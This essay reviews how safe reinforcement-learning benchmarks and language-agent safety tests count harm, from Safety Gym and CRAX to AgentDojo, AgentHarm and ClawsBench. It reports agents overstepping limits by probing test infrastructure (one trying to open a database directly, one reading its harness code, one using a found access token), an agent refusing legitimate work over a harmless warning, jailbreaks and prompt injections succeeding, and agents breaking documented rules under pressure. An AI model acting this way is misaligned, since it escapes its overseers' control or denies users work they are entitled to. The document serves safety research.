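Ray and colleagues ranked algorithms first by whether the final policy met the budget. An agent that failed this test ranked below every agent that passed, whatever either had done during training. They compared cost rate and return only among the agents that passed. By this rule CPO did worse than both Lagrangian methods, though it earned more than twice as much reward. With Doggo, CPO's violations were even slightly larger than those of unconstrained PPO.

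This contradicted the earlier experiments, in which CPO had kept closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method. Achiam had led the development of CPO, so the team had no obvious motive to make it look bad. Achiam attributes the failure to the prediction step. CPO kept the predicted cost within the limit, but the real cost was higher. Achiam also infers that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the earlier ones.

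The two sets of experiments also used different versions of CPO. In most of the earlier tasks, CPO had a second network that predicted whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state, and added that risk to the cost as a safety margin. Ray and colleagues left out this margin. That can't fully explain the difference in results, because CPO nearly met the limits in the earlier tasks even without the margin. But the margin corrected almost all of the remaining error in those tasks, so it might have helped in Safety Gym too.

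Another reason may be that the Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next, so λ keeps rising while the cost stays over budget, whatever the cause. CPO starts afresh at each update, so if its predictions are always too low, it can make the same mistake every time. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their comparison also used only three runs per environment, and they warn that none of the results should be taken as the best an algorithm can do.

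### Agents that have to keep making mistakes

Agents trained with any of the five algorithms "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", as Ray and colleagues put it, and better tuning would not change this. The algorithms are *model-free*, meaning they don't learn to predict what their actions will do to the environment. They also have no *replay buffer*, a store of past experience to learn from again, so they learn from each batch of data and then discard it.

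Suppose the PointGoal robot has learned to avoid hazards so well that it entered none in its latest 30,000 steps. The cost signal is zero throughout that batch, so nothing in the data favours detours over shortcuts. The next update makes the robot faster but may also weaken its tendency to avoid hazards, since the same weights control both. Any weakening appears in the cost data only when the robot drives into a hazard again.

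Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had already seen this in the video game Pong, as they report in *Trial without Error*. They declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone and penalized an agent for moving its paddle there. The penalty was larger than any reward the agent could win in an episode, but the agent never stopped entering the zone. After it had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

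To find the cause, the researchers measured how often another agent tried to enter the zone while a safeguard blocked it. It tried about once in 80 episodes. This could have been chance, since the agent picked its moves partly at random, so they made it always choose its preferred move, but the attempts did not become rarer. The agent was forgetting because it was still learning. When the researchers stopped its weights from changing, the attempts fell to about one in 330 episodes with partly random moves and to none without them.

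It is less clear that a replay buffer would solve the problem. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent with a buffer of a million past steps, and it didn't stop causing catastrophes either. But the algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1, so the agent may have kept causing some catastrophes because they earned it more reward than the penalty took away.

### A person who can say no

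The safeguard in the Pong experiment came from a method in which a person checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty as if it had taken the original action. The agent can then learn from the mistake without carrying it out.

Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so Saunders and colleagues trained a second network, the Blocker, on the person's decisions. After about four and a half hours of human supervision, the Blocker took over permanently. They set it to err on the side of blocking too much.

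They tried this on three Atari games. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting their own defensive barriers. The agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that weren't used to train it, including one the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

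The method worked less well in Road Runner. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. Agents can also gain from it, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where they score more than on the second. The first Blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger because the position was so unusual. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, 50 times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight.

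The larger obstacle is human time. The time needed is the time to judge one action, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs and by the number of actions a person has to watch for each example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 actions, or a little over four hours in total. The total was this low because the untrained agent often tried catastrophic actions. A careful agent takes much longer to supervise this way. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions, a person would have had to watch about 100,000 actions per example, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose dangers are spread over many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

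The method also works only if the environment is slow enough for a person to recognise and avert danger at the last moment. Robot researchers still use intervention where those conditions hold. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most current systems still rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's own method gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

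### Making the mistakes in imagination

Ray and colleagues thought agents with a memory or a model of their environment were more promising. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built an agent with both in *SafeDreamer*. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and uses that experience to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the observation, reward and cost that will follow an action. The agent still has to meet some hazards to learn to predict their cost, but it can learn from each encounter many times.

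One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. It generates many sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict the reward and cost of each. If enough of them stay within the budget, it picks the most rewarding of those. Otherwise it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. After several rounds of refining the candidates, the agent carries out only the first action and plans again. A faster version instead trains a policy on imagined episodes 15 steps long, with a Lagrangian penalty on their cost.

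Both kinds of imagined episode are short, so an agent could choose a path that looks safe for 15 steps but leads to a collision soon afterwards. SafeDreamer therefore also trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from a given state. Huang and colleagues compared it with a planner that had a perfect simulator instead of a learned model, but no safety critic. That planner struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short planning horizon. They also blame inaccurate critics for the poor results of model-free Lagrangian methods when the budget is close to zero.

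SafeDreamer was tested on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only camera images, with five runs per experiment. The version that learns from imagined episodes earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. Safety depended heavily on the accuracy of SafeDreamer's world model, because changes that made its predictions less accurate also made it harder for the agent to reduce that cost.

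SafeDreamer trained for 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for the Point and Car robots in the 2019 experiments. Shorter training reduces total harm, but the cost rate doesn't reflect this. At a rate of 0.025, a run of 2 million steps contains 50,000 unsafe steps, while a run of 10 million contains 250,000.

Huang and colleagues used the cost rate as one of their three measures and report that their agents behaved safely from the start of training. But the 94.3% figure comes from test episodes run after the 2 million steps, when the networks were no longer changing.

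## Later test suites and the move to scoring the final policy

For every algorithm, Ray and colleagues reported both how far the final policy exceeded its budget and the cost rate over all of training. Most later suites kept the separate cost signal and the budget, but their main tables cover only the final policy. Gronauer (2022) made this choice openly in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, where violations during training do not count as long as the policy meets the limit at the end. Robots often learn in a simulator before they operate in the real world. Failure in a simulator breaks nothing, and the agent needs bad outcomes to learn from, so the policy only has to be safe by the time it controls a real machine.

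This argument applies only to a robot that stops learning when it leaves the simulator, and Gronauer doesn't claim otherwise. All five algorithms in the experiments committed violations during training, and Gronauer infers that methods of this type may be unsuitable for exploration with real robots.

### Testing with exploration switched off

Bullet-Safety-Gym combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged Ant) with four tasks, which makes 16 environments. During training, the agent adds random noise to its actions to explore. Gronauer reduces the noise steadily towards zero over the run and switches it off for the test.

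The test can therefore miss harm caused by exploration. Suppose the household robot has learned to pass 5 centimetres from the vase, but exploration makes it swerve by up to 10 centimetres. It will regularly hit the vase during training but not during the test, because it doesn't explore then.

The fading noise may also explain why CPO did so much better here than in Safety Gym, where it ended well over the limit. Gronauer used a similar version of CPO, also without the extra safety margin, and it ended within the limit in 13 of the 16 environments and at most 21% over in the others. Gronauer credits the fading noise, but also tried nine combinations of settings for CPO in each environment and reported the best. With four runs per combination, each score required 36 training runs, and a real robot would do harm in all of them.

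*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reported more of the learning process. Its machines are simpler: a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a quadrotor drone that flies in one or two dimensions. The suite also supplies the equations of motion, so researchers can compare conventional engineering controllers with reinforcement learning. For the cart, the paper plots the share of time each controller spent violating a constraint against the amount of data it had trained on.

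One controller started with a model of the cart whose physical parameters were 150% too high, and corrected its predictions from data. Another was a PPO agent with a *safety layer*, a filter that adjusts actions it predicts to be unsafe. After training, the two violated the constraint about equally often, but the first had needed much less data. Scoring only the final policies would rate them about the same, even though the PPO agent needs far more training and accidents can happen during training on a real machine. The plot has no running total, so it doesn't show how much harm either did overall.

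### Replacing Safety Gym

Safety Gym became hard to use because it relied on mujoco-py, software that connects Python to the physics simulator MuJoCo. Support for mujoco-py ended after 2021, and it worked only with particular compiler versions. A team led from Peking University built Safety-Gymnasium directly on MuJoCo, so researchers can install it with one command.

The new suite keeps Point, Car and Doggo, and adds a racing car and a four-legged Ant. New tasks include running around a circle without crossing a boundary, and moving forward as fast as possible under a speed limit. In the vision-only tasks, the agent sees camera images instead of lidar readings, and the scenes are more realistic than Safety Gym's, which use plain geometric shapes. In the multi-agent tasks, several agents control different parts of one body. Two agents might each drive half of the Ant's joints, with a shared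 reward and separate cost limits. In another set of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. One finger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but turning it more than 10 incurs a cost.

*Safety-Gymnasium* compares 16 algorithms across 54 environments. It predicts that more agents will train directly in the real world, where safety matters most. Yet its main tables omit the cost rate and give only the reward and cost of trained policies, measured over ten rounds of evaluation with a cost limit of 25.

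In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% compared with unconstrained PPO and earned 45% less reward. The cost reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because unconstrained PPO had an average cost of about 742 per episode and merely meeting the limit of 25 would have required a 97% reduction. The lost reward is not necessarily a fault, because the tasks reward speed that the constraint forbids.

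Navigation was harder, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in 6 of the 20 navigation tasks in the main table. With the Doggo robot, it stayed well under the limit when pressing buttons but earned only 1% of PPO's reward. Results also depended on the implementation. In PointGoal1, the team's version of PPO-Lagrangian incurred 1.5 times the permitted cost, while OpenAI's original incurred 0.77 times.

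*Safety-Gymnasium* does look at training in one chart, which sorts the costs that each algorithm incurred during training into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian was in the two extreme bands more often than CPO, as one would expect of a penalty that overshoots in both directions. A version with PID control entered the strongly unsafe band less often and earned a similar reward, which supports Stooke and colleagues on a point that *Saute RL* had disputed. The chart shows how often an algorithm was far over the limit, but not how much cost it incurred in total.

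### A suite that kept the cost rate

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest exception. It scores each algorithm on reward, cost and cost rate, all relative to unconstrained TRPO. The suite also adds drones, robot arms and "ghosts", which are hazards that move slowly towards the robot.

They also set the budget to zero, so that no violation is acceptable. CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods could not reach zero violations. The Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but lost much of their reward with the more complex robots. The CPO-based methods earned nearly as much reward as TRPO but had difficulty keeping the more complex robots safe.

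Two other algorithms in the comparison show that the cost rate includes harm during training that a test of the final policy would miss. Both correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, and both need data to learn which actions are unsafe. Zhao and colleagues therefore let them train without any constraint for the first third of the run. If TRPO's cost is roughly steady, this warm-up gives them a cost rate of about a third of TRPO's, even if they incur no cost afterwards.

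### A trillion steps in two weeks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) at Eindhoven University of Technology built CRAX, the newest of these suites, mainly for speed. It runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. In their paper, *CRAX*, they report training up to 200 times faster than in comparable suites that simulate on ordinary processors. In a direct comparison on three tasks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, and CRAX at between 340,000 and about a million.

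CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Some are harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the new ones, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot has to walk without using certain feet, a two-legged walker has to step between hazards, and a robot arm has to reach around hazards. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps each, with ten random seeds. The 1,920 runs, nearly a trillion steps in total, took two weeks on one processor. The team estimates that they would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

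They scored each final policy over 128 test episodes and called it safe if its average cost was below 25. A method won a task if it earned the most reward among the safe policies. No method dominated:

| Method | Tasks won, out of 24 | Share of tasks in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O (raises its penalty while over budget) | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (limits each update, like CPO) | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO (alternates between raising reward and cutting cost) | 3 | 58% |
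| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, unconstrained | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with the *Saute RL* method | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit of 25 only once, at 25.3, but its reward was often low. On the hardest Goal task it scored 7 and P3O scored 56, both within the limit. On the hardest task for the six-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was zero. Unconstrained PPO did best on two tasks because the fastest way to do them already had a cost below 25, so the limit had little effect.

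The low rewards may partly reflect poor settings. PPO has a parameter that restricts how far each update can move the policy. In a separate experiment with three seeds, a stricter value raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest Push task from 25 to 81, higher than FOCOPS's reward at any setting, while the cost stayed under 25. Tomilin and colleagues could check this because their simulator is fast.

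They could also check how many seeds a comparison needs. With three seeds, the margin of error on a final score averaged about 40% of the score. With five, it averaged 22%, and adding more seeds reduced it only a little. In two tasks, the first three runs had similar scores by chance, which made the margin misleadingly narrow. The 2019 comparison used three seeds, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

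Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even unconstrained PPO. In the other three, every method earned less reward from images than from ordinary sensor readings, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the limit.

### What happened before the final test

Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that two algorithms can end with the same reward and cost after very different training, so in an appendix they measure four of the methods during training, on the easiest level of each task. One measure, *reward efficiency*, is the average reward over the whole run divided by the best final reward that any constrained method achieved. The other, *cumulative violation*, is the average cost above the budget during training, divided by the budget. A value of 0.5 means the excess averaged half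 the budget, or 12.5 per episode.

P3O won the most tasks and learned fastest, with an average reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It also exceeded the budget during learning by more than the other three methods in all but three tasks. In two of those three, no method exceeded the budget.

The contrast is sharpest in the task where a humanoid runs under a speed limit. P3O's final policy had a cost of 19.3, which counts as safe because the budget was 25 per episode. During training, however, its excess over that budget averaged more than 25 per episode. Over 500 million steps, in episodes of at most 2,000 steps, that adds up to more than 6 million units of cost over budget. PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version also exceeded the budget during training but met it at the end. FOCOPS never exceeded it but hardly learned to run.

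PID control again reduced violations. In every task where PPO-Lagrangian or the PID version exceeded the budget, the PID version exceeded it by less. In Push and Circle, all four methods exceeded the budget noticeably.

Cumulative violation, like the measure Stooke and colleagues used, does not count cost within the budget, so a training run in the Goal task could accumulate 12.5 million units of cost and still score zero.

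In another experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on the hardest level with no constraint for half of the available steps, then continued training its network with a safe algorithm for the other half. This helped in the task where a walker has to step between hazards, because agents trained safely from the start had become too cautious. In the robot arm task, most methods were still over the limit at the end. Scoring only the final policy can encourage this approach, even though on a real machine it would mean spending half of the training time with no attempt to avoid harm.

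### Learning without exploring

*Offline reinforcement learning* removes exploration. The learner trains on a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and costs from the past behaviour of other agents or people, and it doesn't act until training is over. In the safe version, it has to find a policy that stays within a cost budget.

An agent trained offline on a fixed dataset does no harm during its own training, so only its final policy is left to score. But collecting the data may have done plenty of harm. If the dataset is the log of the household robot that broke 130 objects, later robots can learn from those accidents without repeating them. Collecting a log of only careful behaviour would have done less harm, but the log would contain few examples of what to avoid.

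An offline learner also cannot check its guesses during training. If nobody in the log ever reached over the vase, the robot may wrongly learn that reaching over it is safe, and the mistake will show up only when the robot starts work. Testing the final policy is therefore especially important, and a simulator is the best place to do it.

### How far the count had moved

| Suite | What it reports about training | What it reports about the final policy |
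|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | Cost rate, in the main results | Reward and violation of the limit |
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Share of time in violation, plotted against training data | Control error and violations |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Cost curves, which don't affect the score | Reward and cost, with exploration off |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | A chart of how often costs were far from the limit | Reward and cost |
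| GUARD (2023) | Cost rate relative to TRPO, beside the other scores | Reward and cost relative to TRPO |
| CRAX (2026) | Cost above the budget, for four methods at the easiest level, in an appendix | Reward and cost |
| Offline datasets | Nothing, since the learner doesn't explore | Reward and cost |

Measuring harm during learning had become less central to this field, but it had not disappeared. GUARD reports the cost rate next to the other scores, and so do Huang and colleagues for SafeDreamer. The original standard was also less strict than it may seem, because the 2019 ranking already put the final policy first. A handful of suites is a small sample, and papers on single algorithms may matter more.

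These simulators report the cost at every step, so totaling it for the whole run takes one addition per step, and CRAX already logs costs throughout training. Difficulty of measurement therefore can't be the reason for the move to scoring the final policy.

Faster simulators make the total easier to ignore. Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Ray and colleagues gave the Point robot, and they made some tasks harder because their simulator could run the extra training. Each step of their Point robot represents 0.008 seconds, so the full run amounts to 46 days of continuous driving. The collisions from 46 days of driving a real robot would be hard to leave out of the results, but in CRAX the whole run takes minutes and damages nothing.

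## What safety tests for language agents measure

A typical safety test for a language agent uses a model with frozen weights. The tester gives the model a task and some tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer system. The model acts until it finishes or runs out of time. A program, a person or another language model then decides whether the agent completed the task and whether it did any harm. Finally, the tester resets the sandbox for the next task.

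### One verdict per run

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as running each task once or a few times and summarising the agent by a single safe or unsafe rate. The older measurements would fit easily into this procedure. Suppose an office agent must clear out an inbox but keep certain emails. Over three attempts, it deletes three protected emails, then one, then none. Safety Gym's method would record a cost of 1 for each deletion, compare the average of 1.33 per attempt with a limit, and add up the total of 4. A typical agent test would record that two of the three attempts were unsafe.

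That rate would be the same if the agent had deleted 300 emails on the first attempt, or if it had got worse over the three attempts. The order of the attempts does not matter as long as the weights are frozen and every reset is complete, because no attempt can then affect another and any improvement is luck. A tester can then multiply the rate by the number of attempts to get the expected number of unsafe runs. This calculation is no longer valid if the agent keeps notes between attempts or the damage stays.

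Safety tests for language agents have no obvious equivalent of the budget in safe exploration benchmarks. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "budget" to mean a limit on an agent's tokens, time, money or energy. It treats safety as a separate constraint and recommends measuring how often an agent violates its constraints during a task, as well as how the task ends.

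Lin and colleagues' own complaint is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that behaved well in one run may do harm in the next. Their method, BOA, explores many possible continuations of a run and estimates the probability that the agent stays safe. This gives a better estimate of the risk in a single attempt. But every path starts from the same state, so BOA cannot show what happens on a second attempt after the first has gone wrong.

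*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 tests published between April 2023 and March 2026. It classes 34 as sandboxed and only one as running on live systems. Twenty-four of the 40 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Sixteen look for a specific forbidden action, such as calling an attacker's tool. These tests usually check whether the action happened at all during the run, rather than scoring each step.

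The survey classifies the tests along six dimensions, including the source of the danger, the realism of the environment and the scoring method. None of the six covers how harm adds up over repeated attempts. Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the tests and found no evidence that the tests rank models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a measure that equals 1 when all rankings match.

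### Three early tests

ToolEmu (2023) tests whether an agent makes mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting the wrong file, when the user means no harm. GPT-4 simulates 311 imaginary tools by generating their responses, so a deleted file exists only as text and there is nothing to restore. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks.

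*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests for misuse, in which the user asks for something plainly harmful. One task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The scoring program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model checks only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent gets partial credit for partly completing the task. GPT-4o's average harm score was 48.4% when the user simply asked, and 72.7% when the request came with a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get past a model's refusals.

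In AgentHarm, the tasks themselves are harmful, so an agent that fails them for lack of skill looks safer. The tools have no side effects, so a wrong guess along the way has no bad consequences in itself. Most of the tools also help the agent correct itself. For example, if it invents a file name, it gets a message that the file does not exist and can try something else.

The third kind of harm comes from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and plants an instruction, such as to send the attacker as much money as possible. The test has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. For each pairing, one function checks whether the agent completed its task and another checks whether the attacker succeeded.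 Attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate program screened for them.

### ClawsBench

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) contains working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Each accepts the same commands as the real service and keeps its contents in a database. The software takes a snapshot of the databases before every task, and an evaluator scores the task by comparing the databases afterwards with the snapshot.

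Of the 44 tasks, 20 test only whether the agent can do the work and are scored from 0 to 1. The other 24 contain a danger and are scored from −1 to 1. On these, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that does irreversible harm, such as forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails, gets a negative score. Some dangers are injected instructions, and others are the agent's own mistakes, such as removing a colleague from a channel merely because they are on leave. A run counts as successful at 0.8 or above and unsafe below 0.

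Li, Choe and colleagues tested six models in four *harnesses*, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. They also switched two aids on and off: instructions for using each service, and a page of ten general rules about safety and thoroughness. They ran each task five times in each of 33 combinations of model, harness and aids. Technical faults ruined 36 runs, leaving 7,224.

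Without either aid, the models completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks on OpenClaw, the one harness that all six shared. They also did almost no harm, mainly because they could not work out how to use the services. With both aids, the results on OpenClaw were:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks with harm | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
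| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

ClawsBench sets no limit on harm, but a reader can add one. If the limit were one unsafe run in ten, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would qualify, and Gemini would rank first because it completes more tasks. Without a limit, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first. The margins of error make either choice uncertain. The true rate of unsafe runs could be from 3% to 19% for Gemini and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low rate also partly reflects refusals to do legitimate work. On OpenClaw, it refused in 39 runs because of a harmless warning that authentication was off. Similarly, some of the four-legged robots trained under constraints in Safety Gym stayed safe because they hardly learned to walk.

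### Harm that a snapshot erases

Because the ClawsBench score depends only on the final state of the databases, it can miss harm from actions that the agent later reverses. Suppose an agent gives an outsider access to a confidential file and withdraws it ten minutes later. The list of permissions is then the same as before, although the outsider may have copied the file. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a language model reviews the agent's actions one by one, and a single unsafe action fails the whole run even if the agent later corrects it.

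Neither rule measures how much harm the agent did. *SafeManip* (2026), a test for robots that handle objects, comes closer by reporting the share of time steps the robot spends in an unsafe state. This is nearly Safety Gym's cost rate, except that it covers only test runs, not training.

Some harm also outlasts the run. While cleaning up an inbox in one ClawsBench run, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 20 filters that would send future emails from legitimate senders straight to the trash. In a real mailbox, those filters would keep deleting messages until someone noticed. ClawsBench removes them when the next task begins, and the run can't score below −1 however many emails they would have destroyed.

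### Probing the test itself

All six models also probed the test's infrastructure. Li, Choe and colleagues looked for this in the runs without aids, where the agents had to find out for themselves what they could do. A typical agent listed the system's settings, found a service's address and access token, and fetched a description of the commands the service accepted. GLM-5 got into the imitation Slack this way and posted messages.

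Much of this was a search for tools, and an employee with no instructions might do the same. But some agents went further. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to open the email database directly, and went back to the normal interface only after the system's permissions blocked it. GPT-5.4 read parts of the program that was running it. How often GPT-5.4 probed depended heavily on the harness, from 4% of these runs on OpenClaw to 80% on Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

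This is exploration in the old sense, but it affects the score only if it changes the databases. Li, Choe and colleagues count some of the failures that came with trial and error. With both aids, each run averaged about 1.5 badly formed requests that the services rejected and 0.16 permission denials. The paper lists these as errors, separately from harm.

Li, Choe and colleagues developed the page of general rules by trial and error. They ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,200 times without the rules, sorted the things that went wrong, and wrote ten rules to prevent them. In the main experiment, the rules reduced the share of safety tasks in which this model did harm from 48% to 33% in the same harness.

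Without the rules, about 26% of all the model's runs in that harness, including those on ordinary tasks, ended with a negative score. If the 1,200 earlier runs were similar, about 300 of them did harm. This harm occurred during learning, although it was the researchers who learned and the model's weights stayed the same. Nobody was hurt because the office was imaginary. If a company wrote its rules after watching an agent make the same mistakes in real mailboxes, it would have to count all 300 runs as harmful to real people.

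The lessons were also sometimes wrong. One tells agents to ignore instructions embedded in documents and emails. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed this rule and ignored a genuine legal requirement, amending five contracts it should have left alone.

### When failed attempts are free

Resets make an even bigger difference when a test allows several attempts at a task and counts any success. This measure, called *pass@k*, is common in tests of programming ability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

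pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The measure suits a model that only writes code. The tester runs five versions of a program and keeps the one that works, and the four failures only use some computing time. An agent's failed attempts are different because the agent has acted in each one.

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database. It succeeds in 40% of attempts, and half of its failures permanently destroy a record. Its pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If it works on the real database and stops at its first success or after five attempts, the expected number of failures is 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵, or 1.38, so it destroys about 0.7 records per task on average. The 92% figure applies only if every record can be restored before each new attempt. Otherwise, attempts made after a record is destroyed would start from a damaged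 database and might be less likely to succeed.

ClawsBench avoids this problem by averaging over its five repeats. Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw had an average success rate of about 56% over all 44 tasks. It succeeded at least once in 28 of them, so its pass@5 would be 64%, but that figure ignores every failed attempt, including those in which the agent did harm.

A high completion rate can hide harm even without retries. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), four coding agents completed 95.1% of their tasks on average. In 58.2% of all cases, they completed the task and also caused the harm being tested for. This headline figure excludes harm in failed runs, which an appendix measures separately. The exclusion matters little here because fewer than 5% of runs failed, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that usually fails.

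Tests of attacks sometimes count repeated attempts, but the attacker makes those attempts, not the agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried each of five kinds of attack 25 times in an extended version of AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Some attacks must have been much harder than others, because if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

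AgentHarm has a similar measure, which keeps the highest harm score from five attempts. On this measure, the score for Mistral Large 2 with a jailbreak rose from 67.4% to 90.8%. Both measures suit an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but neither adds up the harm across attempts, so five successful frauds count the same as one.

Further attempts can do harm within a single run too. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gives agents tasks they cannot complete without breaking a documented rule. A harness that pushed the agent to keep trying raised the share of runs with violations from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) also found more violations under such pressure, across 12 open models. When agents broke a rule they had come across in their working environment, they had usually read it and written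 it down first.

### Tests that let something carry over

A few tests come closer to the older idea, because the agent keeps something from one task to the next. *HarnessRisk* (2026) is not one of them, even though its agents' harnesses store information between sessions. The testers restore the workspace and the stored information before each of its 128 cases. They run every case three times and report the average. With GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 75.6% of cases.

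*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a personal assistant that learns. After each of five tasks, the agent can revise its standing instructions, how it uses memory or its set of reusable procedures, while its weights stay frozen. It then takes five safety tests. An agent that has learned to be thorough, for example, might give a stranger more of its user's private information than a request requires. *SEABench* compares each agent with an otherwise identical one that takes the tests without having learned anything.

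The agents that had learned completed more of the later tasks than their twins in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures in every comparison, while the twins had none. That contrast exaggerates the danger, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the twin would pass and the learning agent would fail. They present the search as a way to find failures, so its results can't show how common such failures are.

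SEABench gives an agent a reward to learn from but, unlike Safety Gym, no cost signal for unsafe behavior. During the learning tasks, a judge tells the agent how well it completed the work, and the agent can try up to three times. Das and colleagues hide the safety score from the agent so that it won't affect how safely the agent behaves. They also switch off learning before the safety tests and report only the failures in those tests. If an agent leaked a medical record on its first try at a learning task and corrected itself on the second, the results would not include the leak.

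*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) plots a running total of harm. An agent handled 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent kept a memory of earlier messages, and an automated judge looked for violations such as leaking private information. Total violations rose as the agent worked through the mailbox. They also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

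Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore dropped the running total and used a fixed set of test messages. They gave these to copies of the agent that had processed different numbers of emails, and did not let the copies remember the test. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory had answered the same message safely and the unsafe content came from the stored memory. The violation rate tended to rise as the memory grew.

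This is a sound way to find out whether memory causes harm, but the running total measured how much harm occurred, whatever the cause. A leak is just as bad for the person whose details are exposed if it was caused by a sensitive email rather than the agent's memory. The total number of leaks therefore matters to someone deciding whether to let the agent handle a mailbox for a year.

*Trust No Tool* (2026) sets an exploration budget of three rounds for probing unfamiliar tools, some of them malicious, before it scores a final decision. With one or two rounds, a GPT-5.4 judge that read the record of the probing approved both harmless and malicious actions. It began to tell them apart at the third round and did better with six. Exploration helps here, but the budget limits the number of rounds, whereas Safety Gym's would limit the harm done during them.

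### Five questions

Six of these tests compare with the older suites as follows:

| Test | Is harm recorded at each step? | Is there a limit on harm? | Does anything persist between attempts or tasks? | Do failed attempts count as harm? | Can the agent learn where the hazards are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | No, one score per run | No | No | Partly, through partial credit | No |
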